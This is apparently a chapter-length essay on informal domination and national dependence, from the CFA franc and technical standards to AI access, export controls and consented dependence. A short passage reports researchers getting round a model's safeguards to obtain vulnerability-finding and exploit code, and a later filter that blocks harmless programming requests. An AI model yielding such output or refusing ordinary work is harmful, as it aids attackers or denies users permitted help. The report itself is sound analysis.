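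The CFA franc is harder to classify. It concerns only one area of policy, but it affects wages, prices and budgets throughout the economy. In most years French representatives were a minority on the board and could not give orders. In 1993 France came close to dictating one very large decision, and Ivorian and Senegalese voters could not hold it to account. Before 2019, then, France had a share in governing the members' money, and its control over the exchange rate could sometimes go further. The reform has done much more to reduce France's power to direct decisions than to make leaving easier.

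The test is difficult to apply when both sides agree. If Argentine landowners wanted what Britain wanted, their policies don't show whether Britain could have overruled them. Disagreements are therefore the best evidence. In 1884 Britain and Egypt disagreed about whether to abandon the Sudan, and the Egyptian prime minister resigned. American manufacturers, by contrast, got the tariffs they wanted even though Britain disliked them.

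### Whether it is the same wrong as colonialism

Renzo holds that colonialism requires exercising authority over a people, which excludes Argentina, because Britain claimed no authority there. The board in Dakar is harder to classify, because French officials voted on it under a treaty and so had some legal power over African money. But the member states had signed that treaty and could withdraw from it, which no colony could do. Renzo could therefore condemn the pressure of 1993 as a different wrong from colonialism.

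If the colonial wrong requires only control over a people's deliberation, and not authority over them, then Egypt suffered it, because its ministers could debate the Sudan but could not keep it against Britain's wishes. On this view, Argentina may not have been wronged in this way, because its congress could have rejected the debt settlement and accepted the consequences.

Renzo and Nkrumah seem to disagree about which victims are worse placed to complain. Renzo holds that a colony loses the right to complain and an independent country keeps it, while Nkrumah says the victims of neocolonialism have no redress. Both can be right, because a country may have a valid legal claim but no court or parliament that will make anyone answer it.

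Ypi's standard of equal terms gives a clearer result for the old CFA arrangement. France had seats at the central bank in Dakar, while no African government had one at the Bank of France. France had some reason to want a say over the risk, since it guaranteed the currency. But in 2019 it gave up its ordinary seats and kept the guarantee, so it is hard to believe that the guarantee ever required them.

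Agrawal and Buchanan hold that the wrong of colonialism lies in treating people as unfit to manage their own affairs, and on that view informal control can commit the same wrong. Strict loan conditions alone don't show that it has. Greece's lenders supervised its budget and made it cut pensions between 2010 and 2018, but they may treat all weak borrowers this way. A permanent foreign seat on another people's central bank is more suspicious, because it remains when there is no crisis. In 2019 Patrice Talon, then president of Benin, defended the coming reform partly on these grounds. MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying that "psychologically" it was not good for the old model to continue, given what sovereignty and managing one's own money meant to people. He could be right even if French votes at the central bank in Dakar had never changed a decision.

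## Technical standards as a way of governing others

France had seats on the board that managed West African money. A country can also shape what others do without a seat on such a board, if they need its technical standards to trade or communicate. A standard here is a shared way of doing something that lets people deal with one another, such as a plug, a file format, an accounting rule or a language.

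The American legal and political theorist David Singh Grewal analysed this influence in his book *Network Power* (2008). In a Carnegie Council talk about the book, also titled *Network Power* (2008), he asks which word processor you would use to send a proposal to a stranger abroad. At the time the obvious answer was Microsoft Word, whatever you thought of it. As more people adopt a standard, it becomes more useful and its rivals become less useful. Network power is the resulting pressure to adopt the standard.

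A dominant standard puts pressure on people to adopt it without anyone having to give an order. Grewal thinks this explains why people join global arrangements eagerly and then resent them, and he compares the pressure to informal empire. According to *Network Power*, Guzzini's (2009) review of Grewal's book, Grewal calls the choice to adopt such a standard free, because the adopter makes it, but not voluntary, because keeping a different standard would put the adopter at too great a disadvantage.

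Tiffany Wong (2009), in *Review Essay*, rightly finds it obvious that the pressure to conform grows with the number who already do. Less obviously, countries can choose freely, one at a time, and all end up with a standard that suits them worse.

### Ten countries and two standards

Suppose ten countries, one of them a technological leader, choose between the leader's standard and an alternative. A standard's value to each country is its fit (how well it suits the country's needs) plus one point for every other country that uses it. The leader's standard has a fit of 6 and the alternative 10. If all ten used the alternative, each would get 10 + 9 = 19.

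Now suppose seven countries already use the leader's standard. The eighth gets 6 + 7 = 13 by joining them. If it chooses the alternative along with the two remaining countries, it gets 10 + 2 = 12, so it joins. The ninth then gets 14 by joining and 11 by staying out, and the tenth gets 15 by joining and 10 by staying out. All ten end up with 15, four points less than if they had all chosen the alternative. Nobody threatened anyone, and none of the last three made a mistake. A country that now switches on its own gets only 10.

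Much depends on how the leader's standard got its first seven users. With only six, the next country would have done better with the alternative, by 13 to 12. The leader may have started earlier, or used aid or conquest. English first spread largely through empire, and later through American films and trade. Grewal thinks it no longer needs either to spread, because so many non-native speakers use it with each other.

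If the leader's standard has a fit of 12 instead, all ten countries get 21, which is more than the alternative would have given them. But the followers still did not write the rules, and the leader can rewrite them to suit its own companies, lowering the fit for everyone else. No follower gains by leaving on its own until the fit drops below 1, because 1 + 9 equals the 10 it would get outside. A standard that serves the followers very well today can therefore leave them open to domination if someone controls it, as Microsoft controls Word. No government has that kind of control over English.

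### Who writes the rules

Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), account for 85 percent of all international standards for manufactured goods. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises research on these bodies by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. The standards are formally voluntary, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country may therefore write into law a standard that none of its engineers helped to draft.

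Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than two thousand firms, conducted over two hundred interviews, and concluded that a country's economic power does not determine its influence in these bodies. Firms do better when they learn early what is on the agenda and when their country speaks with a single voice. European firms are better organised for product standards and usually prevail there, while American interests usually prevail in financial reporting rules. This is fairly encouraging for a small country like Tavra, since good organisation is easier to achieve than a large economy. But a country needs firms with something at stake before it can organise them, and Tavra may have none.

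Countries can also gain influence by writing a standard before others join. Grewal gives an example in Public Ethics Radio's *David Singh Grewal on Network Power* (2009). In 1995 the rich countries of the OECD began to negotiate a Multilateral Agreement on Investment among themselves, expecting poorer countries to join later, one by one. Some negotiators said they had limited the talks to OECD members to get a "high-standards" agreement. Each poor country would have been free to refuse, but it might then have lost investment from most of the rich world. The talks collapsed in 1998 amid protests. Grewal is much less worried about standards that everyone affected writes together than about countries conforming, one at a time, to a standard that others have already written.

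### Rules that spread through markets

The European Union can set rules for people elsewhere without negotiating with them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this effect in "The Brussels Effect" (2012). A company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow European rules. If making a separate version for other markets would cost too much, the company follows the same rules everywhere. It may then ask its own government to impose them on local competitors.

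This happens only under the conditions Bradford sets out in *Exporting Standards* (2014). The regulator needs a large market, competent officials and a willingness to be strict. It must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. And companies must find it impossible or too expensive to behave differently in different places. Mergers are a clear case, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US Justice Department had cleared it. An American official conceded that "we have no power to change EU law".

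Critics have called this regulatory imperialism. Bradford replies that the EU was writing rules for its own market and that the effect abroad was mostly a by-product. But in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she says that EU institutions have become more aware of the effect and that it is a useful instrument of foreign policy, which weakens her reply. The reply also doesn't address the objection that people abroad are bound by rules they had no part in making. A Kenyan who grows beans for European supermarkets must meet European limits on pesticide residues and has no vote on them, whether or not the officials in Brussels were thinking of Kenya.

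A better defence of the EU is that Europeans are entitled to decide what they eat, and Kenya can still make its own rules for beans sold in Nairobi. Under the test for when influence becomes rule, the EU directs too few of Kenya's decisions to count as governing it.

### Being shut out of a network

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks around the world. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, and that states with power over a hub can use it to collect information or deny others access. The United States has done both with SWIFT. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under an EU sanctions rule that Washington had pressed for.

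In that case Europe and America agreed. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after a nuclear agreement with Iran, but two years later the United States abandoned the agreement and restored its sanctions. European governments objected, and Farrell and Newman report that the French finance minister said America was not the "economic policeman of the planet". SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway. Britain, France and Germany set up Instex, a separate channel for trade with Iran, which completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Companies had little reason to join a channel that hardly anyone used, especially when it might get them into trouble with Washington.

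Exclusion requires control over a service as well as a popular standard. Nobody can stop Iranians from using the metric system. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has long worked on internet standards, thinks there is "very little power expressed in standards themselves", and that the power lies in how people implement, deploy and use a technology. That fits SWIFT, where the format of a message matters much less than who can refuse to carry it. It partly fits the ten countries too, since they are trapped by the number of other users. But who writes the standard still matters, because its content determines how well it suits them.

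### Who writes AI standards

ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, whose secretariat is the American national standards body. Each participating country has one vote. National bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, and many of them work for technology companies, which can afford to send people to meetings for years. Singh and Sengupta (2025) say in *Sovereign AI* that even India, which wants to shape global norms for AI, lacks the institutions to influence technical standards. Most countries have a much smaller technology industry than India's.

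Some AI standards start with a company rather than a committee. In November 2024 the American company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation. Every tool that supports the protocol makes it more useful to everyone else, which is the mechanism Grewal describes. Anyone may use it free of charge, so nobody can easily exclude a country from it, but most governments first encountered it as a finished product.

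The United States and China are both trying to spread their own technology and rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data systems to models and applications, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on America's adversaries. The same month, his government's AI Action Plan criticised Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Three days later China published its own plan, which supported developing AI standards through ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, and it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Bradford noted in 2021 that China was exporting its standards by building infrastructure abroad.

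Rivalry gives other countries some choice, as it did when Egypt turned to Moscow for its dam. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States controls 75 percent of the world's computing power for AI and China 15 percent. Most countries can more easily choose whose standards to adopt than write their own.

The EU hoped to repeat the Brussels effect with its AI Act of 2024. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* quotes the EU's governments as saying that the law "can set a global standard". In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to weaken it. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, attributes this to pressure from the United States and American technology companies. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made relief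 from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to Europe's digital rules. However, European companies had also asked for a delay, and Europe's own standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies needed to comply, so it is hard to tell how much of the retreat Washington caused.

### The language and values of a model

An AI model also has defaults, meaning the language it handles best and the opinions it tends to express unless told otherwise. Singh and Sengupta ask whether a country really controls an AI system built at home if the training data reflect other countries' values, but they do not measure how far this happens.

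In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao and colleagues put questions from international surveys of values to five OpenAI models. The default answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told to answer as someone from a particular country, the later models gave answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of the countries and territories. Newer models may have different leanings.

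Defaults spread differently from Grewal's standards. Word is useful to each user because others have it, but a chatbot can explain fractions to a Tavran child just as well if no one else in Tavra uses it. Tavra could therefore switch to another model without losing contact with anyone, and a ministry that dislikes a default can often change it with a written instruction. Most users, however, will leave the defaults alone. If every school in Tavra used the same foreign model with its defaults unchanged, the company that trained it would have some influence over how Tavran children discuss religion or their country's civil war, without anyone in Tavra having decided that it should.

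A dominant language also puts a burden on people who don't speak it. Grewal gives the example of a Brazilian whose Yanomami parents have moved to a shanty town. He needs Portuguese at once to speak to the people around him, and keeping up Yanomami becomes a luxury. Grewal still thinks a shared second language could help small languages survive, if those who gain most from it helped pay for teaching it. Similarly, AI that works badly in Tavran puts most of the burden on Tavrans, who must either learn English or pay to improve the model.

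### Voice, compatibility and exit

Shared standards bring large gains. A crane in Mombasa can lift a container packed in Shanghai because both ports use the same dimensions, and hardly anyone in Kenya minds who chose them. Separate AI systems for every country would cost more and work together less well. Every standard, even one that a people sets for itself, also binds someone who would have preferred another. In 1955, 83 percent of Swedish voters rejected driving on the right. Parliament made them switch in 1967 anyway, largely because Sweden's neighbours already drove on that side.

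This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a country must write all its own standards. It is less good where a standard settles something people care about for its own sake, such as when the police may scan faces in a crowd. It also leaves out control over later changes. Swedes gave way to their neighbours' habits, but their own parliament decided when, and they could vote it out. The followers among the ten countries have nothing similar. How badly the leader can treat them depends on how they can leave:

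| Way of leaving | Value after leaving | Lowest fit they would put up with |
|---|---:|---:|
| One country alone | 10 | 1 |
| Seven countries together | 16 | 7 |
| One country, with a perfect adapter | 19 | 10 |

An adapter here is anything that lets users of the alternative deal with users of the leader's standard without loss. It protects a follower better than a large coalition does, and the follower does not have to persuade anyone else to move. For most technical matters, then, compatibility would answer much of the objection. But *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) points out that a country can switch only if an alternative exists. Belli wants countries to be able to change suppliers, adapt systems and take part in making rules, but also warns that open technology is of limited help to a state with nobody able to modify or check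 it.

Countries that want to leave a standard together must organise in advance. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool enough computing power to make their dependence reversible, without trying to build everything themselves. Singh and Sengupta propose that a country open itself to foreign AI until the next step would add as much risk as benefit. This rule is sensible for a country acting alone, but it treats the benefit of openness as fixed, when much of it depends on which systems other countries choose. A tenth country that joined the leader's standard because nine others had would be following the rule correctly.

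A say in writing standards could protect the countries that follow them without any country having to leave. *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* (Kamath and Teevan, 2025) argues that the EU should write open protocols and standards together with India, Brazil and Japan instead of regulating for them. That would help those three countries more than it would help Tavra, which would still receive a finished text. A vote on the final draft gives smaller countries little influence if the important choices came earlier, so they would need money to send experts from the start. They would also need a say over revisions, because a leader that must get their agreement cannot change a standard at will to suit them less well.

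A country can lose even a fair vote, so Grewal suggests that international rules include opt-out clauses, perhaps at a price, that let a country depart from a rule without breaking the law. Tavra could hardly demand an opt-out for the width of a shipping container, but it would have a strong case for one on face recognition, because the other members lose little if Tavran police work under stricter rules.

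## How an AI leader limits other countries' options

If Tavra wins its opt-out on face recognition, its police can follow the stricter rules only if they can buy a system that complies with them. That depends on decisions made in an AI leader, a country whose firms and government control AI systems, chips or computing power that others cannot readily replace. The leader's government can refuse the Tavrans access or attach conditions to it. Its companies can set the defaults of the systems Tavrans use, or sell so cheaply that it isn't worth Tavrans building their own. Some of this happens without anyone giving an order, which makes it harder for Tavrans to know whom to complain to.

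### What a hospital's AI depends on

An AI system that reads X-rays in a Tavran hospital runs on specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at about 70 percent in mid-2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. The hospital also needs computing power, meaning thousands of these chips in data centres. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the research group Epoch AI's 2025 data on large clusters of AI chips. Few hospitals own a data centre, so most rent computing power from a cloud company. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 percent of the cloud market in 2025.

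The hospital also needs a model. American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies make the best ones that anyone can download. Finally, the hospital depends on updates. The strongest models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can change or withdraw them overnight.

The American government owns very little of this, but it can use export controls to forbid sales to foreigners, including sales of many chips that TSMC makes with American technology. Export controls caused long delays in Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026).

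The United States also depends on other countries. American AI relies heavily on chips from TSMC, which needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In theory, the Netherlands could do great damage to American AI by withholding those machines. In practice, it has kept ASML's best machines out of China, largely because the United States asked it to. Tavra doesn't have even this theoretical leverage, because it makes nothing the United States needs.

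### The cutoff of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations, which could use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

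The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was losing money and had a strong reason to play down the risk. But if it is right about Kimi, the order cut off America's allies without keeping this ability from attackers.

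Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners". There were more than a hundred of these partners, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

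The cutoff probably did little lasting harm, since it ended in less than three weeks and people abroad could use other American models. But because of a single letter, users in every country lost access to a model within hours, and nobody outside the United States had any part in the decision.

### Asking to be a trusted partner

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The host, French President Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that such AI models could be dangerous, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he urged the United States not to keep the technology to itself, and warned that American firms could lose value if their customers feared a sudden cutoff. He also promised more money for French AI.

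The European Commission accepted that governments may need to act against serious risks, but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," said its spokesman Thomas Regnier (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that European and American financial systems are so closely connected that both sides gain if Europeans can use the best models safely (The National, 2026).

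India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest and named neither the United States nor Anthropic. In his speech, published by PMIndia, he said that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to protect their infrastructure. His premise is also a reason to give undemocratic countries access, because an attack on their banks can spread too. He may have asked only for democracies because he thought others would misuse the models, or because Washington was more likely to agree to that.

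Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the strongest claim, saying on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Taken literally, this is too strong. Germany does not rule the countries to which it refuses to sell tanks, and a government that sincerely believes a model is dangerous may keep it at home. The allies had a better complaint, that the United States had encouraged them to rely on it and then cut them off without warning or a hearing. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 set out to "ensure our allies are building on American technology".

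At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed a way round the ban with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. This would have given America's friends most of what they wanted, but the United States would still have decided whom to trust and could have changed its mind. Modi's speech went further and proposed common standards and testing like those in civil aviation, where no country decides alone which others may fly.

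### What the allies got

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the US order ended the offer within days. Meanwhile, two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an earlier preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Europe therefore got access about three months late, and through negotiation with a company.

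American policy still uses the phrase "trusted partners". In early August the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before release. Some trusted partners also get early access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration would not publish the framework, its thresholds or the list of partners. It was still refusing in early November, according to The Information. A government that is not on the list therefore cannot find out how to join. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

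Refusing access does involve an order, but the order goes to a company, and the people it affects most may live in other countries. Anthropic could publish its objections, send a co-founder to meet Lutnick, and sue if that failed, but a bank in Lyon had to hope that Macron would raise the matter.

### What the Emirates agreed to

The United Arab Emirates has gained access to large numbers of American chips by accepting conditions. Under American pressure, its main AI company, G42, began to remove Chinese equipment and sold its shares in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. In May 2025 the two governments announced a plan for a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to a White House fact sheet, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to America's, to stop American technology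 from reaching others, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

These conditions have different justifications. A seller of sensitive equipment can reasonably ask the buyer not to pass it on. Paying for data centres in America does not obviously make the chips in Abu Dhabi safer, so that condition looks more like part of the price. The promise about national security rules goes further than either, because it concerns the Emirates' own laws.

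Removing Chinese equipment also weakened the Emirates' position in later negotiations. American officials knew that G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers and that going back to them would now cost more.

The Emirati government could bargain over the terms because it had money that American companies wanted, and it could have refused them. Tavra has no such money, though a poor country may have something else to offer. Iceland, for example, gave OpenAI high-quality data in Icelandic in return for help with preserving the language. The people who live under the terms can contest them only through their own government, which in the Emirates they did not elect. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios in July that trusted partners should help to set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Whether a government's agreement removes the objection to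 such terms is a separate question.

### Defaults that arrive as updates

When Fable returned in July, it had a new filter that Anthropic had trained while working closely with the US government. The company admitted that the filter would block harmless requests more often during routine programming. A programmer in Lyon therefore received a different tool, shaped partly by American officials, and could not keep the old one. The change was small and had a sensible purpose, but a developer can change what a model will say about a war or a religion in the same way.

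OpenAI offers governments more control over defaults through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which adapts ChatGPT to local languages and needs. Six of the eighteen national projects that Meinhardt and colleagues found deal only with education. Governments still cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. If a problem comes from the model's training and can't be fixed with written instructions, a ministry's only options are to ask OpenAI to change the model or to look for another supplier.

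Nobody orders Tavrans to accept a default, and many will never notice it. This makes a default easier to escape than a ban but harder to argue about, because the company may have chosen it months earlier without thinking of Tavra. A large customer may persuade the company to reconsider, but a single school probably won't.

### Why Tavra may not build its own

Suppose Tavra has 2 million people who would use an AI system, and developing a Tavran one would cost $100 million a year, or $50 per user. A foreign company spends $5 billion a year on a much better system with 500 million users, or $10 per user. Leaving aside the cost of running the two systems, the foreign one is better and $40 cheaper per user each year. Almost every Tavran hospital and school will choose it, and Tavran engineers will look for work abroad. A Tavran system would then cost even more to build in ten years.

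No one has to plan or order this, since it follows from the foreign company's size. Tavrans also gain from it every year in which nothing goes wrong. Their parliament could still pay the difference, at $80 million a year. If the chance of a serious cutoff in any year is one in twenty, the subsidy would pay for itself only if a cutoff would cost Tavra more than $1.6 billion. The loss would have to be even larger to make up for the worse system Tavrans would use in the meantime, so a parliament could reasonably decide against the subsidy.

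The case is different if the foreign company sells below cost until its local rivals close, or if the company's government subsidises exports to keep other countries dependent. Tavra then has a foreign decision to contest, and might use competition law or import duties. Otherwise, Tavrans can complain only to their own parliament about what it chose to support.

### Sovereignty as a product

Many governments try to escape this dependence by spending money, and companies in the leading country readily sell to them. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the main products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as "sovereign AI", and looked less systematically at smaller companies around the world. By June 2026 they had found 25 countries with what Nvidia calls "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI.

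They conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". The products keep a country's data at home and give some local developers their first real access to advanced chips. But a country that builds everything on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite a lot of code to use another company's. Two French cloud companies, S3NS and Bleu, have French owners and operators but run on technology from Google and Microsoft. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which is welcome but implies that such an order is possible. Most of the smaller companies also depend on foreign chips or models.

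Stanford's AI institute discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that one of the four researchers consults for Google. These ties hardly weaken the main finding, which contradicts what those companies tell their customers. They give more reason to be cautious about the brief's advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers, though that advice is probably right for most countries.

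The brief relies on public announcements, so it cannot show how long a country could manage after a cutoff, which can matter a great deal. If a Tavran hospital uses a model that runs in America, a letter from Washington can stop it the same evening. If the model runs on Nvidia chips in Tavra that Tavrans control and that have no connection to the supplier, the same letter only stops Tavra from buying replacements. Tavra still depends on the supplier, but it has perhaps several years to find another one or negotiate.

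### Models that nobody can recall

To run a model in this way, Tavra needs a copy of it. The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it. Once Tavra has a copy, no government can switch it off. Tavra could use the best foreign system every day and keep an open-weight one ready in case of a cutoff. This backup would cost much less than a national model.

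The copy does not improve by itself, however, and Tavra would need chips to run it and engineers to maintain it. Within a year or two it would be well behind the best systems, which matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers may have newer ones. Tavra's engineers could test how the model behaves, but they could not tell from the published weights what data the developer trained it on. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, Tavra would depend on decisions in China for the next version.

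On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

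China's draft rules cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would make it harder for them to get a copy they could keep. Washington's order in June, by contrast, cut off the use of a model that stayed on American-run computers. If China applied its rules strictly, Tavrans might use excellent Chinese AI every day without any protection against losing access. If it readily approved open-source releases, little would change.

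The American framework from August reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Nolan reports that some smaller developers still fear it because customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. If companies in both countries stopped publishing their best weights, Tavra could keep the copies it had but would have to rely on somebody else's computers for any better model.

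## Can a people be wronged by dependence it chose?

Suppose Tavra's elected parliament knows all this and still signs a contract with a foreign AI company to serve Tavra's hospitals, schools and tax office. Its members have read about the cutoff of June 2026 and accept the risk because the service is good and cheap. A people that has the right to govern itself surely also has the right to buy things from abroad, including things it will come to depend on. Outsiders who stopped the Tavrans for their own good would be treating them much as colonisers treated their subjects.

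Mill took a similar view of trade in *On Liberty*, where he argued that laws meant to make a product hard to get infringe the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. One of his examples, China's ban on importing opium, is awkward because China's own government had imposed the ban and Britain had gone to war after China enforced it. A people's freedom to buy from abroad includes the freedom to refuse, so Tavra's parliament may tax or ban foreign AI, even though a foreign government may not decide the matter for it.

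International law also lets a people choose a good deal of dependence. Under the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 1541 (XV)* (1960), a colony can reach self-government through independence, free association with another state, or integration into one. A people that chooses free association must do so voluntarily, through "informed and democratic processes", and it keeps the right to settle its own constitution and to change its status later. Integration has stricter conditions, since the two peoples must have completely equal rights, the people that joins must already have free political institutions, and every adult must be able to vote on the change. The resolution mentions no right to leave after integration, which may explain the stricter conditions.

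The Cook Islands has been in free association with New Zealand since 1965, and its people can end the arrangement by changing their constitution. That right doesn't protect them from pressure. In 2025 New Zealand paused millions of dollars in funding after the Cook Islands signed agreements with China without, in New Zealand's view, consulting it properly.

Resolution 1541 deals with colonies, so it does not apply to a purchase by an independent state. But its conditions are sensible for any lasting dependence. Whether agreeing to dependence removes the objection to it depends on who agreed, what they knew, what else they could have done, and whether they can leave.

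### Two agreements in southern Africa

On 30 October 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, put his mark to a document that South African History Online's *Rudd Concession* reprints. Charles Rudd and two partners, acting for the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, promised him £100 a month, 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and an armed steamboat on the Zambezi. In return, he gave them "complete and exclusive charge over all metals and minerals" in his kingdom. Rhodes used the concession to get a royal charter for his British South Africa Company. The company's settlers occupied part of the territory in 1890, and its troops conquered most of the rest in 1893.

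Two years after that war, three Tswana chiefs sailed to England to keep the same company out of their own countries, in what is now Botswana. According to the Botswanan newspaper Mmegi, the chiefs had never asked for the protectorate that Britain declared there in 1885. Britain now planned to hand it to Rhodes. Khama, Sebele and Bathoen toured British towns, won much public support, and reached a settlement with the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, in November 1895. They gave up land, including a strip for a railway, and kept reserves where they would continue to rule their own people under the queen's protection.

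### Who agreed

Lobengula consulted more than a hundred of his leading men, who disagreed about the concession. But the concession also covered the country of the Shona, who greatly outnumbered the Ndebele and had no say in it. So even if Lobengula fully understood what he was agreeing to, Rhodes did not have the consent of most of the people whose gold he wanted.

The three Tswana chiefs had clearer support from their own peoples. Parsons's *Khama and Jameson* (1997) recounts that Khama and 135 others signed a petition against the company. But the chiefs could not speak for their neighbours. Mmegi's *The Establishment Of The Protectorate (Part 24)* says the company took over two other Tswana areas, with Chamberlain's permission, while the chiefs were touring Britain.

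Mill says that nobody should be free to do as he likes when acting for someone else, "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". He was thinking of husbands and fathers, but governments also act for others. The Emirati government is unelected, so its acceptance of American conditions is weak evidence that Emiratis accepted them. This does not mean that the United States wronged them by signing, since otherwise all trade with undemocratic countries would be wrong.

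An elected parliament does better, but it may still agree to things that mostly affect other people. Roberts (2024) points out that the person who buys an AI system is often not the person it is used on. For example, a police force buys software to predict who will commit crimes, and the people the software picks out never had a choice. Tavra's parliament could look after their interests, but it may not if they are few and unpopular.

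A long contract isn't wrong merely because later generations cannot agree to it yet, since every parliament that builds a dam or borrows money makes decisions for people not yet born. But later Tavrans can reasonably ask to inherit the ability to decide again.

### What they knew

Lobengula later wrote to Queen Victoria that Rudd's party had asked him for "a place to dig for gold" (the letter appears in Macmillan's *African Views of the Scramble for Africa*). According to Cary's *Jameson and Lobengula 1889-90* (1977), Rhodes's agent, Leander Starr Jameson, showed the king the original document in October 1889. Lobengula accepted that it matched his copy but "denied that he understood" that he was giving away all the gold, when he had meant to allow only one hole.

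Charles Helm, the missionary who interpreted, certified that he had fully explained the document to the king. Lobengula also had a reason to disown the deal, because many of his younger commanders opposed it. But Helm also reported that Rudd had promised to bring no more than ten white men to work in the country and to obey its laws. Neither promise is in the text, so the king's complaint that he had agreed to something much smaller is probably true, even if he understood the written words.

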